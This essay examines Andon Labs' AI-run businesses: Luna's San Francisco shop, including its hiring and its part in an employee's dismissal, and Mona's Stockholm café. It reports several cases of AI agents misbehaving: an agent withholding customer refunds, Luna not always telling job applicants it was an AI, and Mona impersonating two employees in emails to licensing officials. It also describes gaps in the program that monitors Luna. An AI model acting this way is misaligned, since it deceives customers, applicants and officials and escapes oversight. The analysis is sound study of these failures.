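| Failing to pursue the goal | o3-mini stops calling its tools | Empty shelves and falling sales | A better model, clearer records or simpler tools |
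| Pursuing a substitute | An agent sells at cost to reach a sales target | The target met, but little profit | A measure closer to profit |
| Using improper means | Opus 4.6 withholds refunds | Higher profit | Rules built into the software and checks on messages |

Claudius may have given discounts because it could not see its costs, which is the first gap, or because it was trying to please customers instead of making a profit, which is the second. A list of purchase costs would solve the first problem, but the owner might have to remove Claudius's power to approve discounts to solve the second.

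Improper conduct is the hardest to detect from the accounts, because an unpaid refund looks like a saving. An owner could have the payment software issue any refund that meets fixed conditions, so that the agent cannot withhold it. She could also check a random sample of the agent's statements to suppliers against its order records, and ask some of the customers who complained whether they got their money back.

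## Andon Market in San Francisco, where an AI manages human employees

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put an AI agent, Luna, in charge. The shop sells books, candles, games, art prints and its own merchandise. Unlike Claudius, which could only ask Andon Labs' staff for labour, Luna chose its own workers, wrote their rules and, in July, recommended dismissing one of them. People were more involved in that dismissal than most headlines suggested.

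### What Luna received and what Andon Labs kept

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna received a company card, a $100,000 budget and instructions to set up a profitable shop there. It could also use the internet, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

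Luna used these to design the brand, pick the stock, and set prices and opening hours. It registered the shop for rubbish collection and arranged an alarm installation. BZH Life, a Ukrainian site that summarised a Bloomberg report, adds that Luna found painters through Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna also applied for a loan.

Andon Labs kept several powers besides signing the lease, although NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* quotes Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, as saying it had given Luna "full autonomy" in everything else.

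| Matter | Luna | Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the design, contractors and opening hours | Signed the lease and obtained permits |
| Stock and prices | Decided both | Discussed some problems with Luna afterwards |
| Money | Spent it with the card | Supplied it, and owns the shop |
| Employees | Interviewed, chose and scheduled them | Employs them, guarantees their pay and settles personnel matters |
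| Luna itself | No say | Chooses the model, receives alerts and can step in |

The workers have contracts with Andon Labs, so they have the same legal protections as its other employees. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the pay. Andon Labs wrote in its launch post that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now", as Fortune (2026) reports.

For day-to-day supervision, a separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then message Luna on Slack. The program catches only violations of rules in the system prompt. Luna kept its attendance policy in a handbook it had written itself, so ignoring the policy for months may not have triggered an alert.

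### Luna's descriptions of its own powers

Thirteen days into the project, Luna wrote *On Running a Real Business*, a first-person text with a section on what it "actually" controls. The section lists what Luna can access, including the bank account, stock records, email, Slack, the phone system and hiring. The list is believable because it matches what Andon Labs and reporters describe. But Luna could have all this access and still have a spending limit or need a human to approve every hiring contract.

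Luna's text also says that Andon Labs gave it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". The lease and employees are real, but Luna loses nothing if the shop fails, because both contracts are with Andon Labs, which would have to pay the landlord and the staff.

These statements are model output, like Mika's interview answers, and may only reflect Luna's instructions. When Sherwood News asked about pay, Luna replied that Andon Labs owned the shop, which is correct, and that Luna's own success was measured by profitability and "brand growth". Only profit appears in the reported instructions, so "brand growth" either came from an unpublished part of the prompt or was Luna's own addition.

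Luna's forecasts warrant the same caution. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted in April that the store would make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They were right. The limit on Luna's card and a list of the decisions that Andon Labs had stopped or reversed would be better evidence of its autonomy.

### Hiring people who did not know their boss was an AI

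Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews over Google Meet with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants received an offer after one call. Luna rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant mentioned not being able to see its face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. According to The Next Web, Luna said that the store being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones.

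The explanation shows a conflict between the shop's interest and the applicants'. Luna expected some good applicants to turn down the job if they knew about the AI manager, so those applicants had a reason to want to know. An applicant who never asked about the camera could have finished the interview without finding out. Ratliff's candidates at HurumoAI, by contrast, all knew in advance that they would work with AI agents. Andon Labs could have prevented the problem by adding one sentence about the AI manager to every listing, rather than relying on Luna to mention it.

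Luna first hired two people. By the time of the dismissal it had hired three, according to Pirate Wires, whose reporter visited the shop and spoke to one of them. With so few employees, often only one was on duty, and the shop stayed closed whenever that person was late.

### Mistakes in orders and schedules

Luna's purchasing mistakes were mostly harmless. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the remaining 999 on sale. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it picked the wrong country from an alphabetical menu on Yelp. Luna could not reproduce the same image twice, so the moon face in the shop's logo was slightly different on every product and on the mural.

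Luna's scheduling mistakes had more serious consequences. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed all the employees to ask whether anyone could come in. NDTV reports that the shop closed for three days because Luna had not scheduled anyone. Luna also understaffed busy weekends at first, but changed this after a discussion with Andon Labs.

According to TechFeed, which summarised an article in The Decoder, Luna approved a seven-day work schedule that may have broken California labour law. Employers there can owe extra pay for a seventh consecutive day of work. As the legal employer, Andon Labs would be liable for any violation, even though Luna approved the schedule. Scheduling software could block such a schedule.

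Customers normally tell Luna what they want to buy over a corded telephone in the shop, and Luna sets up the payment on an iPad. The Next Web reports that in June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty was not authorised to accept cash, a card or an online payment. Torous and Noorily then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, receiving contradictory instructions and payment links that did not work, and the mugs arrived broken.

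The employee was able to sell a mug but had no authority to do so. In an ordinary shop, an assistant can still sell goods at the marked price when the manager is ill. Luna's absence stopped all sales because every purchase went through Luna. A standing rule letting employees sell at listed prices whenever Luna is unavailable would have solved this.

### The shop's finances from April to September

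In April, the founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth of goods. Later that month, other reports put the loss at about $13,000, which may simply be the spending on stock minus sales. If so, the figure left out the value of the unsold stock, which would reduce the loss, as well as rent and wages, which would increase it.

Luna estimated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even. The rent alone is about $250 a day. If half of each sale is left after paying for the goods, $500 in sales would cover only the rent. One employee working eight hours at an assumed $25 an hour would add $200 a day in wages, raising the sales needed to break even to $900. Luna's estimate was therefore probably too low, unless the $500 was the amount left after paying for the goods.

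By August, the shop's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which cited figures from TIME. Five months' rent makes up $37,500 of that $38,814 decrease, which leaves about $1,300 for the net cost of everything else.

That seems too little if the account covered all the bills. At $200 a day, wages for 150 days would be $30,000. With the rent and the first $15,000 of stock, the shop would have spent $82,500 and needed nearly $44,000 in sales to leave the reported balance. Sales may have grown that much after April. Andon Labs may also have paid the rent or the wages from another account, in which case the shop's true loss is larger than the fall in its balance.

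In mid-September, News Anyway reported that the shop had made sales but was still not profitable. If the balance keeps falling by about $7,800 a month, the money will run out around April 2027, almost two years before the lease ends. The Next Web notes that Andon Labs never expected a profit. The founders hope better models will make the shop profitable, and they replace Luna's model when a new one comes out.

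### The employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

Before the employee started work, Andon Labs asked Luna whether the shop had basic rules for its staff. The shop had none, so Luna wrote a handbook immediately. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that under the attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness after a warning to shorter hours or dismissal.

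Luna hired the employee six days after writing the handbook, according to Assodigitale's *San Francisco, l'agente AI Luna licenzia per la prima volta un dipendente* (2026). The employee arrived late for 17 of the 23 shifts with a recorded starting time. One Sunday, when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and excused the other eleven without a warning.

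In one exchange, the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45. Luna answered that this was "no problem at all" and that the shop was always quiet at that time. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

Luna's policy counted only unexcused lateness, so Luna could make it ineffective by excusing almost every late arrival. But even the six recorded cases were twice the number needed for a warning, if they fell within 30 days. Luna did not apply the rule because the handbook was no longer in its working memory. A small program that counted late clock-ins and sent Luna the relevant paragraph after the third would have been enough to remind it.

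*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) recounts another problem from Andon Labs' own post. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed but then refused. The employee bought them anyway. On another occasion, the employee was alone in the shop and wrote that they were going out. Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave", and the camera soon showed an empty shop with its door open. Luna wrote in a note that the incident reinforced "the separation", so dismissal was probably already under discussion.

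Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and for possible grounds for dismissal. Luna found the rules and proposed a documented verbal warning. It did not recommend dismissal yet because it had no earlier formal disciplinary step on file, but it offered to go further if Andon Labs saw a reason.

A staff member at Andon Labs then told Luna that the employee had already had several formal conversations, and asked it to "think about if this is really the right fit". Luna reviewed the whole record again and recommended dismissal. It listed the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions and the employee's unreliability, but also mentioned good qualities. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

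People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson admitted to TIME that the staff member had asked "a leading question" that signalled the outcome Andon Labs wanted.

### Conflicting reports about the model and the warnings

Andon Labs wrote on X that Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, and it is the best source because it ran the system. Mint also gives Opus 4.8, but The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have been the model when the shop opened. News Anyway mentions a third model, Claude Fable 5, in connection with another late arrival in July. All three can be correct for different dates, because Andon Labs changes the model as new ones appear.

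The reports also differ on whether Luna had given earlier warnings. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, writes that Luna had issued repeated warnings before it recommended dismissal. The Next Web adds that Luna had arranged extra training. Both accounts draw on Business Insider's report. But Mint quotes logs in which Luna wrote that no earlier formal step was on file and that it had excused each late arrival as it happened.

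The logs deserve more weight than a reporter's summary because they were recorded at the time of the events. Most likely, Andon Labs' staff gave the warnings in person and Luna had no record of them. Assodigitale reports that one of the warnings was in writing. A journalist who heard that the employee had received several warnings could easily have assumed they came from the manager.

Accounts of Luna's first proposal also differ slightly. TIME called it a formal warning, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, while the log records a documented verbal warning with coaching. The word "formal" is understandable because Luna intended to keep a record of the conversation, but the proposal was milder than the written warning that three late arrivals could bring under Luna's own policy. Luna proposed dismissal only after a person had given it new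 information and a strong hint.

### Who took each step of the dismissal

Fama and Jensen's four steps make it easier to tell Luna's part from that of Andon Labs.

| Event | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the late arrivals | Monitoring | Luna, for 6 of the 17 |
| Noticing the pattern and raising it | Monitoring | Andon Labs' staff |
| Proposing a verbal warning | Initiation | Luna, after a prompt |
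| Proposing dismissal | Initiation | Luna, after a leading question |
| Approving the dismissal | Ratification | Andon Labs' staff |
| Ending the employment | Implementation | Andon Labs' staff, possibly with messages from Luna |

Barmann writes that Luna followed the proper process for informing the employee and the rest of the staff, so Luna may have written the messages. Only Andon Labs could end the contract.

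Luna at most shared the initiation step, and it had no delegated authority to dismiss anyone. Its real authority over the decision was also small, because the staff member already knew about the lateness and had a preferred outcome. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal chooses the option she prefers, which is close to what happened here. If Luna had recommended keeping the employee after the leading question, and Andon Labs had agreed, its influence would have been clearer.

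Petersson argued that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much earlier, and Felix Carson, who works at the shop, told TIME the same. But human managers were involved. If Andon Labs' staff held several formal conversations with the employee, they knew about the problem and could have acted at any time. Perhaps they waited to see what Luna would do. The delay is therefore evidence about the experiment's design as well as Luna's passivity.

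Whether the dismissal was fair depends on those conversations. Petersson called it warranted because the shop had a clearly stated policy. But the employee's manager had sent them many messages telling them not to worry, and a worker could reasonably conclude from these that the policy no longer applied. A clear written warning from Andon Labs would have corrected that impression. According to Profile, a Russian magazine that relayed TIME's report, the employee did not answer TIME's request for comment, and TIME withheld their name by agreement with Andon Labs.

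Carson agreed that Luna was lenient, but he called working for it "nauseating" and said he was there because he needed the job.

Luna also remained lenient after the change of model. In July, when Luna was running on Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late, stopped answering and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe" and recorded the matter as "no issue".

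### Seven models with the same decision

Andon Labs had saved Luna's state, so it could give the same decision to other models. TechFeed reports that the company tested seven models three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time, GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and the other two each did so in fewer than three runs. In total, the models recommended dismissal in between 12 and 16 of the 21 runs.

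More capable models recommended dismissal more consistently. A user on X predicted that GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, would not fire anyone. Andon Labs then tested it, and it recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

Three runs are too few to rank the models. A model that recommends dismissal 70 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of doing so in all three runs. A model that recommends it half the time has a one in eight chance of never recommending it in three runs, which was Terra's result.

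The replays also measured only the last part of the process. If the saved state included the staff member's message, every model was told about the earlier conversations and given the same hint about the right fit. The test would then show how the models respond when a superior suggests a dismissal, but not whether they would have noticed the lateness. To test that, Andon Labs could start the replay after the third late arrival, with the handbook in memory and no message from a human.

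GPT-4o's low rate of recommending dismissal may reflect a general preference for mild measures, or difficulty in combining a long record into a case against someone. TechFeed points out that users had criticised the model for agreeing with them too readily. That fits its reluctance to dismiss an employee, but agreeing with the staff member who was writing to it would have meant following their hint and recommending dismissal.

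Andon Labs also replayed Luna's search for a replacement. Luna recommended a candidate who had changed jobs often and missed the first interview. In all 21 runs, the models recommended hiring this person, and treated the many jobs as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the dismissed employee, they recommended checking references first in 18 of 21 runs.

Luna could not reach any of the candidate's references. It arranged a paid trial shift anyway and then again recommended hiring the candidate, and the models did the same in 17 of 21 replays. They evidently treated the reference check as a task to attempt rather than a condition of hiring. Andon Labs finally required confirmation from at least one reference. Nobody provided it, and the candidate did not get the job.

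This is a stronger result than the one about dismissal, because the models agreed almost completely and then did not follow a precaution that most of them had recommended. But it concerns a single candidate, who might have turned out to be a good employee. A fuller test would use candidates with known good or bad records and measure how often each model chose the good ones.

Petersson worries about the opposite fault. He told TIME that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless" and follow goals, and that people may not want a future in which such models can dismiss them. The replays do not show whether the more capable models were more ruthless or simply applied a written policy to a long record of lateness. A case in which the policy allows dismissal but the employee has a good excuse, such as a sick child, would help to distinguish the two, because a ruthless manager would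 still dismiss the employee.

### The headlines and the OECD entry

Most headlines attributed the firing to Luna or Claude. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), in TIME, is an example, and *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which The Star reprinted from Inc., compared the shop to a film about killer robots. The articles were more careful than their headlines. TIME reported the leading question, and Inc. quoted Andon Labs' admission that it had needed to remind Luna. Readers who saw only the headlines would not have learned that, according to the logs, Luna first proposed a warning and people then guided it towards dismissal.

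Andon Labs encouraged this reading by opening its announcement on X with the claim that, to its knowledge, an AI boss had fired a human for the first time. The claim to be first also depends on a narrow definition. Profile notes that companies had already used automated systems to dismiss workers, especially in gig work. The new element was the use of a language model as a manager.

Andon Labs can benefit from both Luna's successes and its failures. According to *Andon Labs*, the company's profile page on the website of its start-up investor Y Combinator, it is building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and considers the safety provided by such humans "a mirage". Stories about an AI firing people make those organisations seem close, while stories about an AI forgetting its rules make the company's safety research seem necessary. But the embarrassing details, including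 the leading question, came from Andon Labs, which would have had little reason to invent them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public database of harmful events involving AI. Its entry, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), has a summary labelled as AI-generated and a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. The full title adds that the firing led to financial losses.

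The dismissal in July cannot have caused the shop's losses, which began in April. The employee's lateness cannot explain much of the loss either. If each of the 17 late arrivals had closed the shop for an hour, and the shop normally took in $500 over an eight-hour day, it would have lost about $1,060 in sales, less than 3 per cent of the fall in its bank balance. Rent is a much larger cost, and Andon Labs had agreed to pay it before Luna sold anything.

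The entry's explanation is closer to the facts than its title. It notes that humans took part in the final decision, and it classifies the event as an incident because of the financial loss, which it attributes to Luna's management as a whole. The main harm it records is therefore money lost at a shop whose owner did not expect a profit, and the worker who lost a job is listed only among the affected groups. A count of dismissals by AI based on the titles in such a database would include this one, although people raised the question, suggested the answer and ended the contract.

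## An AI-managed café in Stockholm and its costs to outsiders

In April 2026, less than three weeks after Luna's shop opened in San Francisco, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by another AI agent, Mona. The baristas knew from the job advertisement that an AI would manage them, but the suppliers, police and city officials who received Mona's messages had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

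### What Mona manages

Andon Labs signed a lease at Norrbackagatan 48 and "gave it to an AI named Mona", according to a summary of Lukas Petersson's launch post, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. The location appealed partly because European bureaucracy would test the agent in a new way. Andon Labs also supplied the starting money. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, a copy of an Associated Press report, Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

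Mona wrote the menu, chose the suppliers and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. It obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and arranged internet and electricity. The electricity contract runs for three years, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, so it could outlast the experiment.

Mona also did the hiring. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that about 30 people applied, some with doctorates, but Mona preferred applicants who could make coffee. The first line of the advertisement said that an AI was hiring, whereas Luna's applicants did not always learn this. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista with four years' experience, saw the advertisement on 1 April and thought it was a joke. He got the job after a 30-minute interview, according to Newsbeast, a Greek site that carried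 an AFP report.

People make the coffee, serve customers and take in deliveries. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical side, but rarely visits. Petersson told Fortune that the business had no human "decision-makers". That is roughly true of the menu and the stock, but Andon Labs still decides which model Mona runs on and whether to keep paying for the café.

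Mona first ran on Google's Gemini, but by June Andon Labs had switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grzelczak found the earlier version more relaxed. The later one counted stock down to the box and asked why a table had not bought cinnamon buns. The café was also running out of money by then, so the new model may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Sales and losses from April to November

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (15 May 2026) reported that, soon after opening, the café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in two weeks, or roughly 3,100 kronor a day. AFP reported 50 to 80 customers a day in the first week. These figures imply that each customer spent about 40 to 60 kronor, a believable price for a coffee in Stockholm.

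The café sold well for a new business but had not yet made a profit, although Business Today (2026) had called it "reportedly profitable" in late April. In early May, the Associated Press reported, in an article PBS also published, that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, and Andon Labs hoped the café would later make money.

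When Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited in June, a wall screen showed that 18,486 of 300,000 kronor remained, a loss of about 94 per cent since 15 March. The balance had fallen by another 715 kronor before lunch that day.

The two budgets do not match, since $21,000 is about 200,000 kronor at the exchange rate PYMNTS used, not 300,000. Andon Labs may have added 100,000 kronor between the two reports. If so, the café had up to 147,000 kronor available after early May and used almost 130,000 of it by the June visit. Setup costs would not explain this well, because the café was already open. Alternatively, the Associated Press may have left out part of the original budget, in which case the later loss was much smaller.

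The café was still open in November, although Kotaku had judged from the May figures that it was unlikely to survive much longer. That forecast was reasonable for a business that has to fund itself, but Andon Labs had almost certainly put in more money or paid some of the café's bills from other funds.

By November most customers had stopped coming. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

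Token costs can overtake revenue like this because they depend mostly on how often the agent works, not on how much it sells. Business Today reported in April that Mona worked in 30-minute cycles. If it still does so around the clock and each cycle costs $1, the café pays $48 a day, or 60 cents per customer with 80 customers and $5.33 with nine. Running fewer cycles at night would reduce the bill, but cheaper tokens alone would not make the café profitable, because nine customers spending 60 kronor each bring in 540 kronor, while a barista at an assumed 200 kronor an hour costs 1,600 kronor for an eight-hour day.

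### The decision to stop ordering fresh food

During the June visit, most of the menu was unavailable, and Mona had not ordered any cinnamon buns. In November the display case was empty, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the later findings. Rubel Ali, a barista there since April, said Mona had stopped buying pastries and other fresh food in the summer because some of it went unsold. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. At lunchtime, office workers and families came in, asked for food and left.

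Kenh14 is a secondary source and wrongly says the experiment began in June, but its explanation fits what Nextgov/FCW's reporter saw. If that explanation is right, Mona was minimising waste instead of maximising profit, although it had been instructed to make a profit.

A café that sells fresh food should expect to throw some away. Suppose a bun costs 15 kronor and sells for 40, and customers are equally likely to want 4, 6, 8 or 10 buns a day.

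| Buns ordered | Average sold | Average thrown away | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 kronor |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 100 kronor |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 130 kronor |
| 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 140 kronor |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 130 kronor |

The best order is eight, which wastes 1.5 buns a day. Even a manager who refused to waste anything could order four and earn 100 kronor. Ordering none loses all the profit on buns and the sales of coffee that people would have bought with them.

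Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur quoted by InternetUA, thought the AI was not stupid, but that Andon Labs had told it to run a café without setting proper limits. A rule such as "always have at least four kinds of food" would have prevented the empty display case. But an experienced café manager would not need that rule, and Mona had the sales figures and a barista who could tell it why customers were leaving.

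The mistakes that made Mona famous probably cost much less than the loss shown on the screen in June. In its first weeks, Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, far too many canned tomatoes, and 120 eggs for a café without a stove. If these purchases cost 5,000 kronor in total, that would be less than 2 per cent of the loss.

### The baristas' experience

Grzelczak told Euronews (2026) that Mona was "surprisingly a good boss" that communicated well and gave him a lot of freedom. He could add his own items to the menu and found the job nicer than his previous café jobs, according to Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. When he pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, Mona agreed to stop having them made ahead of time.

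He complained to AFP that Mona messaged him late at night and did not always handle leave correctly, but he said the pay was good. Qahwa World reports that Mona also asked him to pay for supplies in advance. This meant he was lending money to his employer, even if the café repaid him promptly.

Mona, the café's AI manager, also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. According to Nextgov/FCW, it booked an event for 150 people and did not tell the staff. InternetUA instead reports that Mona warned a barista about such an event, but nobody had planned one.

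Some of these problems have simple technical solutions. Slack could hold Mona's messages until the next shift, and a leave system could block shifts on approved days off. Without a hold on messages, an agent that works through the night may keep messaging employees after they go home, which the Associated Press notes is frowned upon in Sweden.

Petersson told Fortune that the café had passed a labour inspection. This is some evidence that basic working conditions were acceptable, but the claim comes from the owner. Unless inspectors ask the staff, they may also not learn that a message was sent at midnight or that a barista bought milk with their own money.

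Grzelczak is the barista in most of the coverage. He spoke to reporters at work, and Mona, his manager, could later read about the interview. His praise is more credible because he also mentioned night messages and lost leave, but one employee's view is weak evidence of how Mona treats staff in general.

### Messages to suppliers, police and city officials

Mona applied for the outdoor seating permit through a police website. The site did not require BankID, the electronic ID that people in Sweden use to log in to many public services, so Mona could apply without a person identifying themselves. It enclosed a sketch of the seating area that it had generated without ever seeing the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision and later granted the permit.

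When Mona noticed a mistake in an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Andon Labs disclosed this in its launch post.

In a more serious case reported by PYMNTS, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to the city officials who handle alcohol licences. An official may rely on such an email as a statement from a real person, and the employee may have to explain something they never wrote. Email software could prevent this by adding a fixed signature that identifies the sender as an AI agent.

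Customers could be harmed too. Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The company that runs the café would most likely be legally liable. Karakaya argued more broadly that a business needs an organisation around the AI that notices its mistakes before they hurt someone. Mona cannot smell spoiled milk or see a dirty counter, so it relies on a barista to notice these problems, and the barista may not have the authority to close the café.

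### Willison's objection and Andon Labs' defence

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, found Andon Labs' experiments interesting but considered it unethical to let them take time from people who had not opted in (*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison, 2026). He compared Mona's messages with an unwanted thank-you email that agents in an earlier experiment, AI Village, had sent to the programmer Rob Pike. Pike only had to read an email, whereas the police had to assess a useless drawing and suppliers had to correct orders. Willison wants a human operator to check any outgoing action that affects other people.

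Hanna Petersson, who works on Andon Labs' technical staff, gave the company's justification in several interviews. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, she says that AI will be a big part of society and the job market, and that the company wants to find the ethical questions, including those about employees' pay and benefits, before that happens.

Her argument supports running the café, but Willison did not ask Andon Labs to close it, only to have a person read the messages before they were sent. The researchers would still see Mona's mistakes, since they could save each bad draft and count it as a failure. They would lose some information about how officials and suppliers react to an AI, but they could ask volunteers to play those roles, or ask suppliers for consent.

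A better defence of Andon Labs is that the harm was small. New café owners also send in bad drawings and change their orders, and nobody requires them to have a supervisor. Suppliers can charge for late changes or drop a difficult customer, but the police have to deal with every application, and time spent on Mona's sketch delays somebody else's permit.

Checking also takes time. Suppose one outgoing message in 20 contains a mistake that takes the recipient 15 minutes to deal with, and a person needs one minute to check each message. Checking all 20 would then take 20 minutes and save 15. Willison could answer that Andon Labs chose to run the experiment and should spend 20 minutes of its own time rather than take 15 from a stranger. The company could also check only permit applications and changes to orders. If one in four of those contains such a mistake, four minutes of checking saves 15.

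Andon Labs has used such a check before. In 2025, its human reviewers stopped an agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company also reviews its agents' records afterwards, but by then a supplier may already have acted on an email. Removing the earlier check made the café more autonomous and shifted part of the burden of its mistakes to outsiders.

### Whether the café is a publicity stunt

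The Verge has suggested that projects like this resemble stunts. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* considered whether Luna's shop was a stunt or a working shop, and the answer was "somewhere in between." That description seems to fit Mona's café. It sells real coffee and employs real people, but Dagens PS reports that Andon Labs sees it more as an experiment than a business idea.

Andon Labs tests AI agents for a living and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it has reasons to want attention. A loss of 281,514 kronor, or roughly $26,000, would close an ordinary small café, but the company can afford it. That is a low price for news coverage in many countries, which may be worth more to the company than a profit on coffee. None of this shows that it staged Mona's mistakes, and it published several of them itself.

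The publicity makes the sales hard to interpret. People came to see an AI-run café, talk to Mona on the telephone and look at the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases. One of the first visitors AFP interviewed was an AI researcher. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote about its own shop that novelty "brings people in once". The fall from at least 50 customers a day to fewer than ten purchases fits that pattern, but customers may also have stayed away because there was nothing to eat.

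Andon Labs could use payment records to separate the two causes. If most of the first customers never returned while the café still had food, novelty explains much of the fall. If many of them came back regularly until Mona stopped ordering pastries, that decision probably caused the fall. A second café with the same menu and a human manager would give a better comparison, especially if neither café advertised who ran it.

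Customers who come for the novelty may forgive a missing sandwich because it gives them a story to tell, but someone with half an hour for lunch will go elsewhere. Early sales to curious visitors could therefore keep both Mona and anyone reading the revenue figures from noticing a bad menu for weeks.

The press also prefers odd or frightening stories. The risk of eggs exploding in an oven makes a more striking story than a slow loss of lunch customers, and Ynet, an Israeli news site, described Luna's part in dismissing an employee as the arrival of "the great nightmare". Reports also repeat old numbers. On 3 November, InternetUA still gave the sales figure from May and named Gemini as Mona's model. Nine days later, Tuutti reported that the café often took in less than Mona cost to run.
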